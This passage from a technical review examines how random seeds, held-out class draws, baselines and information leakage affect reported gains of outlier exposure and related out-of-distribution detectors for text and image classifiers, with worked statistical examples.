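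The intents treated as known are usually chosen at random, and training adds more randomness. A small gain for outlier exposure over the maximum-softmax baseline may therefore be due to chance.

### Repeated draws of held-out classes

In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) measured how much chance affects results when researchers hold out some of a dataset's classes. They used only image data and did not test outlier exposure. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, and compared five detectors: MSP, temperature scaling, ODIN, OpenMax (which estimates a score for an extra "other" class) and Monte Carlo dropout (which averages several randomly perturbed predictions).

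The first experiment used handwritten digits, with five class splits and 100 seeds for each. The AUROC of MSP differed between splits and also varied considerably across seeds within each split. The paper shows these distributions only as curves, without standard deviations.

For four colour-image datasets, one study ran 1,000 simulations per method. Each simulation drew a random split, trained a network and tested it. To imitate a typical paper, the study then picked five of these results per method, averaged them and named a winner, repeating this 10,000 times. ODIN usually won most often, but temperature scaling and OpenMax also had a substantial chance of coming first. On Tiny-ImageNet, when the metric was AUPR with OOD as the positive class, every method won more than 15% of the time, while chance alone would give each of the five methods 20%.

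Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many simulations a standard significance test needed to detect a difference in AUROC between two methods. They compared five methods, which gives ten pairs per dataset, but five or fewer simulations were enough in only six comparisons across all datasets. For some pairs, even 1,000 simulations were too few.

These results probably overstate the problem for a carefully designed comparison. Judging from the description, each method's five results came from separate draws, so one method could get easier splits than another. Testing every method on the same splits removes that advantage. Some of the methods may also be about equally good, so that picking the wrong winner does little harm.

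The proposed remedy is a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the score over random draws until the result is precise enough. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is the standard deviation between draws divided by the square root of the number of draws. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 4 points between draws, the standard error is 1.8 points with five draws and 0.4 points with 100.

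Results can vary from seed to seed even when the OOD data come from another dataset. Kirchheim and colleagues trained classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-100's classes and tested MSP on house numbers and artificial noise. MSP's AUROC fluctuated considerably across 1,000 seeds.

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) gives comparable figures for a text task other than OOD detection. Two of its three seeds happened to hold out the same planning problems, and retraining alone changed the result by 1.5 points. The third held out different problems, and the result changed by 11.0 points. With only five to ten problems per domain, the choice of problems probably mattered more than it would in a large dataset.

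Splits can also repeat in small intent datasets. Two known intents can be chosen from the seven in Snips in only 21 ways, so ten independent draws have a 92% chance of including at least one repeat. Some studies may not redraw the classes at all. Zawbaa and colleagues repeated each experiment five times but write that they kept the intents consistent for each run. If that means they used one draw for all five runs, their averages account for variation from training but not from the choice of intents.

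### Four sources of variation

A comparison of MSP and outlier exposure has at least four sources of random variation:

| Source | Affects MSP? | Affects outlier exposure? | Can both methods share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of the ID training texts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample of auxiliary outliers | No | Yes | No, because MSP uses none |
| Draw of held-out classes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

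With a pretrained backbone, "initial weights" usually means only those of the new classification layer, because every run starts from the same backbone. If outlier exposure starts from an already trained classifier, as in the 2018 experiment, the two methods also share all of that classifier's training.

The baseline and outlier-exposure programs can shuffle the ID texts differently even with the same seed, because the outlier-exposure program also uses random numbers to choose outliers. Using separate random-number generators for ID texts and outliers avoids this.

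Outlier-exposure experiments also need to be repeated with different samples of auxiliary outliers. If every run uses the same 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, changing the initial weights and data order will not show whether those sentences were an unusually helpful choice.

### Seeds in fine-tuned language models

Most research on fine-tuning seeds measures classification rather than OOD detection. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT Large 2,100 times on four tasks, combining different seeds for the classification layer's initial weights with different seeds for the data order.

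Initial weights and data order contributed about equally. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, the standard deviation was 6.1 points overall, 5.8 on average with the initial weights fixed, and 5.9 with the data order fixed. Sharing only one of the two between methods would therefore remove little of the variation.

Some of the variation came from runs that failed to learn the task. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) traced such failures to vanishing gradients, which leave the lower layers of the network almost unchanged. They trained for 20 epochs instead of three and restored a correction that makes the optimiser's early steps smaller. The table gives standard deviations across seeds, in points of each task's metric.

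| Task | Dodge and colleagues, 3 epochs | Mosbach and colleagues, 3 epochs | Mosbach and colleagues, 20 epochs with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 10.1 | 25.6 | 1.8 |
| SST-2 | 0.28 | Not tested | Not tested |

Seed variance therefore depends partly on the training procedure, and also on the task and the model. Mosbach and colleagues found no such instability with BERT Base, and the SST-2 results barely varied even with BERT Large. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa Large with five seeds on 13 tasks. The standard deviation ranged from 0.07 points on a large set of question pairs to 18.2 on a version of RTE. Their table labels these figures variances, but their formula gives standard deviations.

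Classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar text can behave very differently on unfamiliar text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 BERT classifiers on MNLI that differed only in their initial classification weights and data order. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The test measured label accuracy, not OOD detection, but the result is a reason to measure the spread of OOD scores directly instead of assuming that it matches the spread of accuracy.

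### How much OOD scores vary on text

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) provide such measurements over five seeds in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*. They used CLINC150 with its out-of-scope queries as OOD data, and Danish news with tweets as OOD data. The Danish task was to label names in each sentence. The table shows means and standard deviations for some of their classifiers, including several LSTM and BERT variants designed to estimate uncertainty. Each AUROC is for the best of several uncertainty scores, which was not always MSP.

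| Data | Classifier | ID accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | LSTM | 79% ± 0 | 88% ± 1 |
| CLINC150 | Variational BERT | 45% ± 16 | 80% ± 1 |
| CLINC150 | DDU BERT | 79% ± 0 | 88% ± 0 |
| Danish news; tweets | Bayesian LSTM | 93% ± 0 | 65% ± 17 |
| Danish news; tweets | SNGP BERT | 22% ± 35 | 86% ± 6 |
| Danish news; tweets | DDU BERT | 92% ± 0 | 86% ± 1 |

Variational BERT's accuracy varied greatly while its AUROC hardly changed, and the reverse was true of the Bayesian LSTM. However, the LSTM had a macro-F1 of only 7% despite its high accuracy, so it had barely learned to label names. The classifiers that learned their tasks had much steadier AUROCs.

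In a study of a related problem, results varied more across seeds as the test data moved further from the training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained small networks to predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answers were reliable. Their metric is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. For one network tested on science questions, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.03 when the training data came from the same dataset and 0.18 when it came from another task. With training data from the other task, the average over the five seeds was −0.02, but one seed gave −0.33, so a paper using only that seed would have reported a result far below chance.

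How much results vary across seeds also depends on the metric. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) reports OOD detection results over three seeds for documents connected in a network. In one test, a detector's AUPR had a standard deviation of 0.35 points, while its FPR95 varied by 3.2.

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a detector of AI-written Kazakh text. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the detector caught 89.3% to 99.8% of familiar AI-written passages across three seeds with one training recipe, and 32.4% to 99.7% with another. The scores of AI-written passages and a few human ones clustered just below 1, so a tiny change in the threshold could reverse many decisions. MSP scores can cluster near 1 in the same way when a classifier is very confident.

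Training seeds do not always matter much. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) repeated training nine times on images of dog breeds with a fixed class split, and the AUROC of MSP had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.5 points. None of these studies compares the seed variation of MSP and outlier exposure on text, so anyone comparing the two methods there needs to measure it.

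### A paired comparison over five seeds

In a paired comparison, both methods use the same held-out classes, initial weights and in-distribution data order in each run, and the researcher analyses the differences between their results. The AUROCs below are invented.

| Run | MSP | Outlier exposure | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 84% | 4 |
| 2 | 86% | 85% | −1 |
| 3 | 78% | 81% | 3 |
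| 4 | 84% | 82% | −2 |
| 5 | 82% | 88% | 6 |
| Mean | 82% | 84% | 2.0 |

The squared deviations of the five differences from their mean add up to 46. The standard deviation, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval follow:

s = √(46/4) ≈ 3.4

SE = s/√5 ≈ 1.5

95% interval = 2.0 ± 2.78 × SE ≈ −2.2 to 6.2

The factor 2.78 comes from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five runs. The results are compatible with anything from outlier exposure lowering AUROC by two points to raising it by six. If the mean and spread stayed the same, it would take 14 runs for the interval to exclude zero.

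With only the first three runs, the average difference is still 2.0 points, but the interval widens to about −4.6 to 8.6. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026), a study of hand detection in images, uses paired tests with three seeds and acknowledges their limited power. It also states that noise from the seed cancels out in the difference, but this is only partly true when training differs, because the same initial weights may help one method more than the other. In the invented example, pairing lowers the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.5. Pairing should help more when two scores use the same trained classifier, as MSP and the energy score can.

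The interval reflects only what varied between runs. If all five runs hold out the same classes and use the same auxiliary outliers, it does not measure how much the results would change with other classes or outliers.

When results vary more with the choice of held-out classes than with the training seed, it is better to draw new classes for every run. Suppose the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 4 points across class splits and 1 point across training seeds. Twenty runs, arranged as four seeds on each of five splits, estimate the mean difference with a standard error of 1.8 points. Using twenty different splits with one seed each reduces the standard error to 0.9 points, but makes it impossible to estimate how much of the variation comes from training alone.

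### Best seeds and repeated test sets

Reporting the best seed makes a method look better than it usually is. In the example, outlier exposure's best AUROC is 88%, six points above MSP's average, but its average is only two points above MSP's. If two equally good methods had normally distributed AUROCs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs of one would beat a single run of the other by about 3.5 points on average.

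In the runs by Dodge and colleagues, BERT's best validation result on MRPC was 91.4, above the published 90.9 for RoBERTa, which is generally the stronger model. Reporting the best seed persists in intent classification, where the main BANKING77 result in *DeepOpen* (2026) is the best of three seeds. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the test examples for fixed models, so they don't account for the choice of the best seed or the variation between seeds.

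Choosing a seed on validation data is fairer but may achieve little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT Base and BERT Large on MRPC. The BERT Base runs in the top 15% on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Test error across the BERT Base runs had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that this would be only 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. Most of the apparent differences therefore came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For BERT Large, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some runs really were better than others.

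Testing one trained model on ten OOD datasets doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. If the true gain from outlier exposure is zero, but one training run happens to give it a 3-point advantage on every dataset, the results will look like ten independent confirmations of a gain even though they all depend on the same run.

Suppose a researcher evaluates one training run on ten test sets, and the gain has a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs and 2 points between test sets. Treating the ten results as independent gives a standard error of 2/√10, or about 0.6 points, but the actual standard error is √(3² + 2²/10), or about 3.1 points. Adding more test sets would hardly reduce it, because they all share the same training run. The researcher should average over the test sets within each run, then calculate the confidence interval from the averages of separate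 runs.

Repeating only the last part of training can understate how much results vary between random seeds. In an image experiment in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025), changing the backbone's initialisation caused about ten times as much variation as changing the initialisation of the detector on top of it. Training ten detectors on one backbone would therefore have missed most of the variation.

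*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports groups of leading methods that its tests cannot distinguish, rather than naming a single winner. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses 100 different train-test splits to establish its reference results.

### When the gap is too large for chance

Seed variation is unlikely to explain the 2018 gains of 15 to 28 points, which were averages over ten runs. With ten paired runs, the 95% interval extends about 0.72 standard deviations either side of the mean. The differences between paired runs would need a standard deviation of about 21 points for the interval around even the smallest gain to include zero. That is more than the 17 points Ulmer and colleagues found for their least stable detector. More seeds would not resolve the doubts about that experiment's baseline,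 preprocessing and extra epochs, because those affect every run.

Some recent gaps are just as large. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs 13 to 59 points above MSP for Llama 2 classifiers trained with synthetic outliers. But the gap depends on the baseline. In one test, with programming problems as OOD data, it was 23 points over MSP and only 5.5 over the energy score. Seed variation matters more for the smaller gap, and the paper's main table doesn't show the spread across runs.

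Even a two-point gap can be convincing if results vary little between runs. In the product-review experiment by Moon and colleagues, treating the two sets of five trials as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.0 points for the gain from a uniform target. The gains of less than a point in the kFolden experiments would be equally convincing only if results varied much less between runs.

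## Later outlier training and what each method is allowed to see

The 2018 experiment exposed classifiers to Wikipedia sentences and tested them on ten other sources. Later researchers changed the loss, made outliers from the training texts, or had a language model write them. These changes affected how much each detector could learn about the test data in advance, so a higher AUROC may reflect that advance information rather than better training.

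### Outlier exposure with a confidence term

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the two-layer GRU and the WikiText-2 outliers of 2018 but used a different loss:

loss = average over ID texts of [−log p_y(x)] + λ₁ (A − average over ID texts of [maxₖ pₖ(x)])² + λ₂ Σ over outliers Σₖ |1/K − pₖ(x′)|

The λ₁ term compares the classifier's training accuracy, A, with its average MSP on ID texts. If training accuracy is 90%, the term lowers the classifier's confidence when the average MSP is 99% and raises it when training on outliers has reduced the average MSP to 80%.

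The λ₂ term pushes predictions on outliers towards uniform, as outlier exposure does, but it sums the absolute differences from uniform instead of using cross-entropy. Suppose training moves a three-class prediction on an outlier from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The sum of absolute differences falls about eightfold, from 1.13 to 0.13, while cross-entropy's excess over its minimum falls about a hundredfold, from 0.93 to 0.009. Cross-entropy therefore almost stops penalising a prediction once it is roughly uniform, while the absolute differences still leave a noticeable penalty.

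Each classifier trained for five epochs on ID texts, then for two more with the full loss. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ on validation data separate from the test outliers. The results below use MSP as the score and are averaged over ten runs and ten OOD sources.

| ID dataset | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, confidence control | False alarms at 90% detection, outlier exposure | False alarms at 90% detection, confidence control |
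|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 97.7% | 99.2% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| TREC | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| SST | 89.3% | 93.8% | 27.3% | 17.9% |

The text comparison has no results for MSP without outliers, and its outlier-exposure figures seem to come from the 2018 paper rather than a new run. All three AUROCs match the published ones after rounding, and the 89.27% reported for SST is exactly the average of the ten per-source results in the 2018 appendix.

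The new SST result is a 32-point gain over the 2018 MSP figure of 61.6%, but the classifiers behind the older figure trained for five epochs instead of seven. The comparison with outlier exposure is more closely matched, since both methods used the same number of epochs and the same outlier corpus, although only the new loss had its weights tuned within a range for each experiment.

It is also unclear which change produced the extra 4.5 points on SST, because Papadopoulos and colleagues added the terms one at a time only for images. On CIFAR-10, the outlier term raised AUROC from 89.3% to 96.7% but cut accuracy from 94.7% to 92.7%. Adding the confidence term raised AUROC to 98.4% and accuracy to 93.9%. On CIFAR-100, the confidence term added only 0.2 points of AUROC. Its main benefit was to recover some of the accuracy lost to the outlier term, though accuracy stayed 2.6 points below that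 of ordinary training.

### Outliers made from the training texts

A developer can avoid collecting outside text by altering the training texts. In NoiER (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021), the classifier learns to make uncertain predictions on training sentences with added noise. kFolden, which uses left-out classes as outliers, needs one network per class. It can't handle two-class tasks such as sentiment, because each network would have only one class left to predict.

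*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* describes a method that needs only one additional network and works with two classes. It starts from a classifier fine-tuned on ID texts and proceeds as follows:

1. For each training text, rank the words by how much attention the classifier pays to them.
2. Mask the words in that order until the text is further from the known classes, by Mahalanobis distance, than the ordinary training texts are.
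3. Train a network on the original texts and the masked ones, randomly replacing masks with other words.

A request to "transfer money to my savings account" might lose "transfer" and then "savings", leaving a sentence that still sounds like banking but fits no intent. MASKER instead keeps the keywords.

The network trains with cross-entropy on the ID texts and a contrastive loss on all the texts. The contrastive loss treats the pseudo-outliers as one more class, but the classification layer still has outputs only for the known classes, so the detector can use MSP, energy or Mahalanobis distance.

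The researchers reran MSP on the same backbone, RoBERTa Base, with the same learning rate, 10 epochs and five seeds. The amount of training may still differ. Pseudo outlier exposure needs a fully trained classifier to make outliers, and the main text does not specify whether the second round of training starts from that classifier or from the original RoBERTa. If it starts from the classifier, the network gets 20 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 10 for the baseline.

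The paper also reports results for the contrastive loss without pseudo-outliers, so readers can separate the effect of the loss from that of the pseudo-outliers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four pairs of ID and OOD data.

| Training | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.4% | 74.0% |
| With contrastive loss | 70.9% | 82.0% |
| With contrastive loss and pseudo-outliers | 74.4% | 83.3% |

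The full method reaches 83.3%, compared with 70.4% for the usual baseline, a gain of 12.9 points. The pseudo-outliers account for only 1.3 of those points if they are added last, after the new score and the contrastive loss. They improve MSP more, by 3.5 points.

In three of the four pairs, the classifier's labels still apply to the OOD texts. Two of these pairs combine film reviews and business reviews, and the third tests an IMDB classifier on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. In the fourth pair, the OOD texts come from held-out news classes, so none of the classifier's labels is correct. On that pair, the full method raised MSP's AUROC from 74.1% to 74.6% and the Mahalanobis score's from 79.8% to 81.8%. On CLINC150, it gained 0.9 points with MSP and 0.1 with the Mahalanobis score.

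A further experiment replaced the contrastive loss with a uniform target, which makes the method a version of outlier exposure with pseudo-outliers. The results table is labelled as using the Mahalanobis score throughout, but its figures for ordinary training match the MSP results elsewhere in the paper. Against the correct Mahalanobis baseline, the uniform target added 21 points (from 64.6% to 85.7%) with SST-2 as the ID data and Yelp as the OOD data, but only 0.1 points on the small version of CLINC150 and 0.5 on IMDB. The one large gain was on a pair where Arora and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, so flagging the Yelp reviews may have little practical value.

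The comparison favoured the rival scores ODIN and ReAct, because the researchers chose the best settings for both on the test pairs themselves. They still averaged 70.8% and 71.1%, below the 74.4% of MSP with pseudo outlier exposure. That makes the advantage over them more convincing, because pseudo outlier exposure used no OOD texts.

### Outliers written by a language model

Abbas and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to generate outliers for a detector built on Llama 2 13B. The detector has two outputs for the ID classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, and a third for OOD text. It therefore follows the extra-class scheme from CLINC150 instead of being trained to make uniform predictions on outliers.

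The MSP baseline was a two-class version of the same model, fine-tuned on the same ID data. Both versions used the same learning rate and batch size and trained for at most ten epochs, with early stopping. This is a much better control than figures from another paper, although the number of training steps may have differed because of early stopping and the additional synthetic texts.

The table gives AUROCs for six tests. The ID data are public comments in the first four rows and harmful or safe chatbot exchanges about non-violent unethical behaviour in the last two. The column for the best score without outliers gives the highest AUROC among MSP, energy, ReAct and DICE in each test.

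| OOD data | MSP | Best score without outliers | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 41.1% | 69.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Programming problems (MBPP) | 78.5% | 88.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 54.3% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| Statements about minority groups (ToxiGen) | 65.8% | 68.7% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| Exchanges about sex, drugs and weapons | 72.0% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
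| Exchanges with discrimination or hate speech | 53.6% | 59.0% | 74.4% | 86.4% |

On maths problems, MSP was worse than guessing because the toxicity classifier tended to be more confident about them than about ordinary comments. That confidence may be justified, since a maths problem is rarely toxic. Abbas and colleagues still want to flag such problems so that maths and code can bypass a costly harm filter.

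The synthetic outliers contain no test texts, but each test set had its own prompt, written with a lot of knowledge about that set. The SST-2 prompt asks for film reviews, and the ToxiGen prompt asks for implicitly toxic statements about minority groups. The MBPP prompt asks for problems that entry-level programmers can solve, covering programming fundamentals and the standard library, which is close to the paper's own description of MBPP. The GSM8K prompt even requires each solution to end with the answer after four hash marks, as GSM8K's solutions do. If the test texts included solutions, a detector could do well by detecting those marks.

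In one experiment, a detector trained on synthetic toxic statements and maths problems identified every programming problem while accepting 95% of ID texts, although its prompts had not covered programming. The method can therefore generalise beyond the types of text in its prompts, at least from maths to code. Maths and code are both very different from public comments, so this is an easier test than a new category of harmful exchange would be.

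The outliers seem to matter more than how the detector uses them. Abbas and colleagues also trained a separate detector on the synthetic texts and used the original two-class model to assign the labels. The detector's AUROCs were 98.0% on SST-2 and 96.4% on ToxiGen, almost the same as the three-output model's. Bitterwolf and colleagues found something similar for images when they gave several methods the same outliers.

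Keeping the two models separate also protects classification accuracy. In the test on sex, drugs and weapons, the three-output model classified 68.9% of ID texts correctly, compared with 83.5% for the two-class model.

### Methods ordered by the information they use

The table arranges methods by what they use beyond labelled ID texts, starting with those that need the least.

| Additional information | Examples | What a developer needs |
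|---|---|---|
| None | MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance | The ordinary training data |
| Outliers made from ID text | NoiER, kFolden, MASKER, pseudo outlier exposure | The ordinary training data and more computing time |
| An unrelated corpus | Outlier exposure in 2018 | A varied collection of outside text |
| OOD validation data | Confidence control, which also uses an unrelated corpus; MSP with a threshold tuned on unsupported requests | Some OOD examples for choosing settings |
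| A description of the test source | Outliers from a language model given a prompt for each test set | Knowledge of what users are likely to send |
| Data from the test source | Extra-class classifiers on CLINC150; the detectors trained on real outliers by Abbas and colleagues | Examples of the texts to be detected |

The same method can belong in different rows. MSP moves from the first row to the fourth when researchers tune its threshold on OOD queries, as Larson and colleagues did. The row for AP-OOD, the 2026 text detector, depends on which auxiliary outliers a developer supplies.

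When a method with more information scores higher, the extra information may explain the whole difference. Suppose a bank has logs of 500 unsupported requests. MSP, which doesn't use the logs, has an AUROC of 85%, and a new detector trained on them has 94%. To judge the new detector, the bank could train a simple linear detector on the same logs, using the existing classifier's embeddings. If the linear detector reaches 93%, a simple use of the logs could account for eight of the nine points, and the new detector adds only one.

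The bank may still want the detector with 94%. It already has the logs and would catch fewer unsupported requests if it ignored them. But choosing a product requires a different experiment from comparing methods, because the bank needs to know whether future requests will resemble the old ones. It could train on requests from January to June, test on those from July to December, and report results separately for subjects that were absent from the earlier logs.

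### Learning to recognise a dataset

A detector can learn to recognise the dataset its test examples come from, even if none of them appear in training. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect on images in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. They fitted detectors to the features of trained classifiers, so their experiments did not include outlier exposure itself.

They split the ID test images and each OOD dataset into halves, one for fitting a detector and one for testing it. They then compared two protocols:

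| Protocol | ID images for fitting | OOD images for fitting | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within | ID half A | Half of the tested OOD dataset | ID half B and the other half of the tested OOD dataset |
| Hold-out | ID half A | Halves of all the other OOD datasets | The same |

Neither protocol tests a detector on images it was fitted to, and both use the same test images. The difference is whether the detector has seen other images from the tested OOD dataset. If w(t) is the AUROC on dataset t under the within protocol, h(t) is the AUROC under the hold-out protocol, and there are T datasets, the inflation is their average difference:

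inflation = (1/T) Σₜ [w(t) − h(t)]

The experiments tested 11 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on five OOD datasets. They also tested six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, with three seeds each, on six OOD datasets. The table gives average AUROCs. The reference score uses distances to the known classes and needs no OOD data.

| Detector | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
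|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score, nothing fitted to OOD data | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Linear combination of 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear detector using all the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, the linear detector using all the features appeared to beat the reference score by almost ten points, but the gain fell to 2.5 points when the tested dataset was held out. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of almost 14 points became a loss of six.

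The effect is larger when measured by the share of outliers missed at 95% acceptance. On ImageNet, the same detector missed 5% under the within protocol and 35% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 26% and 80%, so a developer who relied on the within result would expect to catch about three quarters of outliers but might catch only a fifth.

Ordinary overfitting, in which a detector memorises its training examples, does not explain the result. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores but enlarged the detector from 13 parameters to about 540,000, its hold-out AUROC on ImageNet fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%, and its within AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%.

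The inflation depended much more on whether the detector's input showed which known classes an image resembled. Lee and Kang gave one detector the distances to every class in a fixed order, so it could use the distance to any particular class. They gave another the same distances sorted by size, which hid the class each one belonged to. The inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100 with the fixed order, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 with the sorted distances.

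For example, questions about red and yellow cards in football might lie near the "lost cards" class of a banking classifier. A detector fitted to football questions could learn to flag texts in that area. It would catch other questions about football cards, but not requests for recipes, which lie elsewhere.

For a linear detector, the effect has a simple formula. Let Δₜ be the vector from the average ID example to the average example in OOD dataset t, measured in units that account for the spread of the data. Let θₜ be the angle between Δₜ and the corresponding average vector for the other OOD datasets. If d′ is the distance between the average ID and OOD scores in standard deviations, then:

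d′_within − d′_hold-out = ‖Δₜ‖ (1 − cos θₜ)

The formula assumes that ID and OOD data have the same covariance. When all the OOD datasets lie in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and there is no inflation. Measures that hid the class had an average cosine of 0.91, while those that revealed it had an average of 0.42. If ‖Δₜ‖ is 2 and the scores are normally distributed, the within AUROC is 92.1%. The hold-out AUROC is 90.1% with a cosine of 0.91 and about 72% with a cosine of 0.42. Across 274 combinations of classifier and input, predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.97.

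Fitting to more OOD datasets reduced the inflation but did not remove it. On ImageNet, with the class distances in a fixed order, the inflation fell from 13.7 points with one other dataset to 8.3 with four. This supports using varied outliers but suggests that a few sources are not enough.

Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's designated OOD validation dataset produced an average inflation within 0.02 points of zero. That dataset was also one of the test sets, so the check was not completely independent. Still, choosing one setting this way seems much safer than fitting a detector to hundreds of features.

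### The pitfalls in OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, lists three problems in OOD research: confusing terminology, inconsistent datasets and erroneous practices. One such practice is choosing a method's settings on the test data, as several well-known papers had done. Another is training on outliers that share classes with the test outliers. An earlier version of OpenOOD had this overlap, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

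The newer version keeps the classes of the training, validation and test outliers separate, but separate classes can still come from the same source. For CIFAR-100, the training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes, and one test set was Tiny ImageNet, which contains smaller images from other ImageNet classes. Outlier exposure raised AUROC from 80.3% for MSP to 88.3% on the group of test sets that included Tiny ImageNet. On the group of less similar datasets, AUROC rose from 77.8% to 81.4%, and several methods that did not train on outliers scored higher.

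With 200 ImageNet classes as ID data, outlier exposure beat MSP by 1.5 points on the harder OOD datasets and lost to it by 1.1 on the easier ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when they resemble the test data. CIFAR-10 is a partial exception, because outlier exposure beat MSP there by more than five points on both groups.

### What could carry over to text

Both studies use images, so their figures do not show how large the inflation would be for text. The reason for the hold-out protocol still applies, because a detector can learn to recognise a text collection by its subject, length or punctuation. The formula could also apply, since it uses feature vectors rather than pixels, but researchers would need to check its assumptions on text embeddings.

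The text methods also differ in how closely they follow each protocol. The 2018 experiment resembles the hold-out protocol in one respect, because it used the same Wikipedia corpus for all ten test sources. Pseudo outlier exposure uses no outside source. The main tests by Abbas and colleagues are closer to the within protocol, but they use a description of the test dataset instead of its texts. In a hold-out version, researchers would write prompts for every test set except one and then test on that one.

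Datasets with different names can share a source. The SNLI test texts in the 2018 experiment were sentences that people wrote in response to photo captions from Flickr30K, and Multi30K extends the same caption collection. SNLI and Multi30K counted as two of the ten test sources. If a researcher used Multi30K as auxiliary outliers and tested on SNLI, the test would include texts about the same kinds of everyday scenes, and possibly the same photographs. The effect of this overlap on AUROC would have to be measured.

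Wikipedia raises a similar issue because it supplied both the auxiliary outliers used in 2018 and some of the topics behind CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. Training on Wikipedia could expose a detector to those topics, but Wikipedia sentences did not reliably help Larson and colleagues' binary classifiers. A shared subject may therefore be a weaker form of overlap than a shared source and style.

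A language model used to generate outliers may have been trained on text from or about the test set. GSM8K, MBPP and SST-2 were all public before Llama 3 was released, so its training data may have included copies or discussions of them. The model could produce a close paraphrase of a test item even if the prompt didn't contain that item. Abbas and colleagues filtered the generated texts for length, quality and repetition. Searching for long word sequences shared with the test set would catch direct copies, and comparing embeddings could catch some paraphrases. A stronger test would use OOD texts written after the model's training ended.

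A pretrained backbone may also have seen text that counts as OOD for the classifier. BERT, for example, was pretrained on Wikipedia. This exposure could help detection by separating the text from ID data in the embeddings, or hurt it by making the text harder to distinguish from ID text. Researchers could test this by pretraining two backbones that differ only in whether the OOD source is included, then fine-tuning both on the same ID data. Testing MSP and outlier exposure on both backbones would show whether pretraining on the source changes the performance gap between the two methods.
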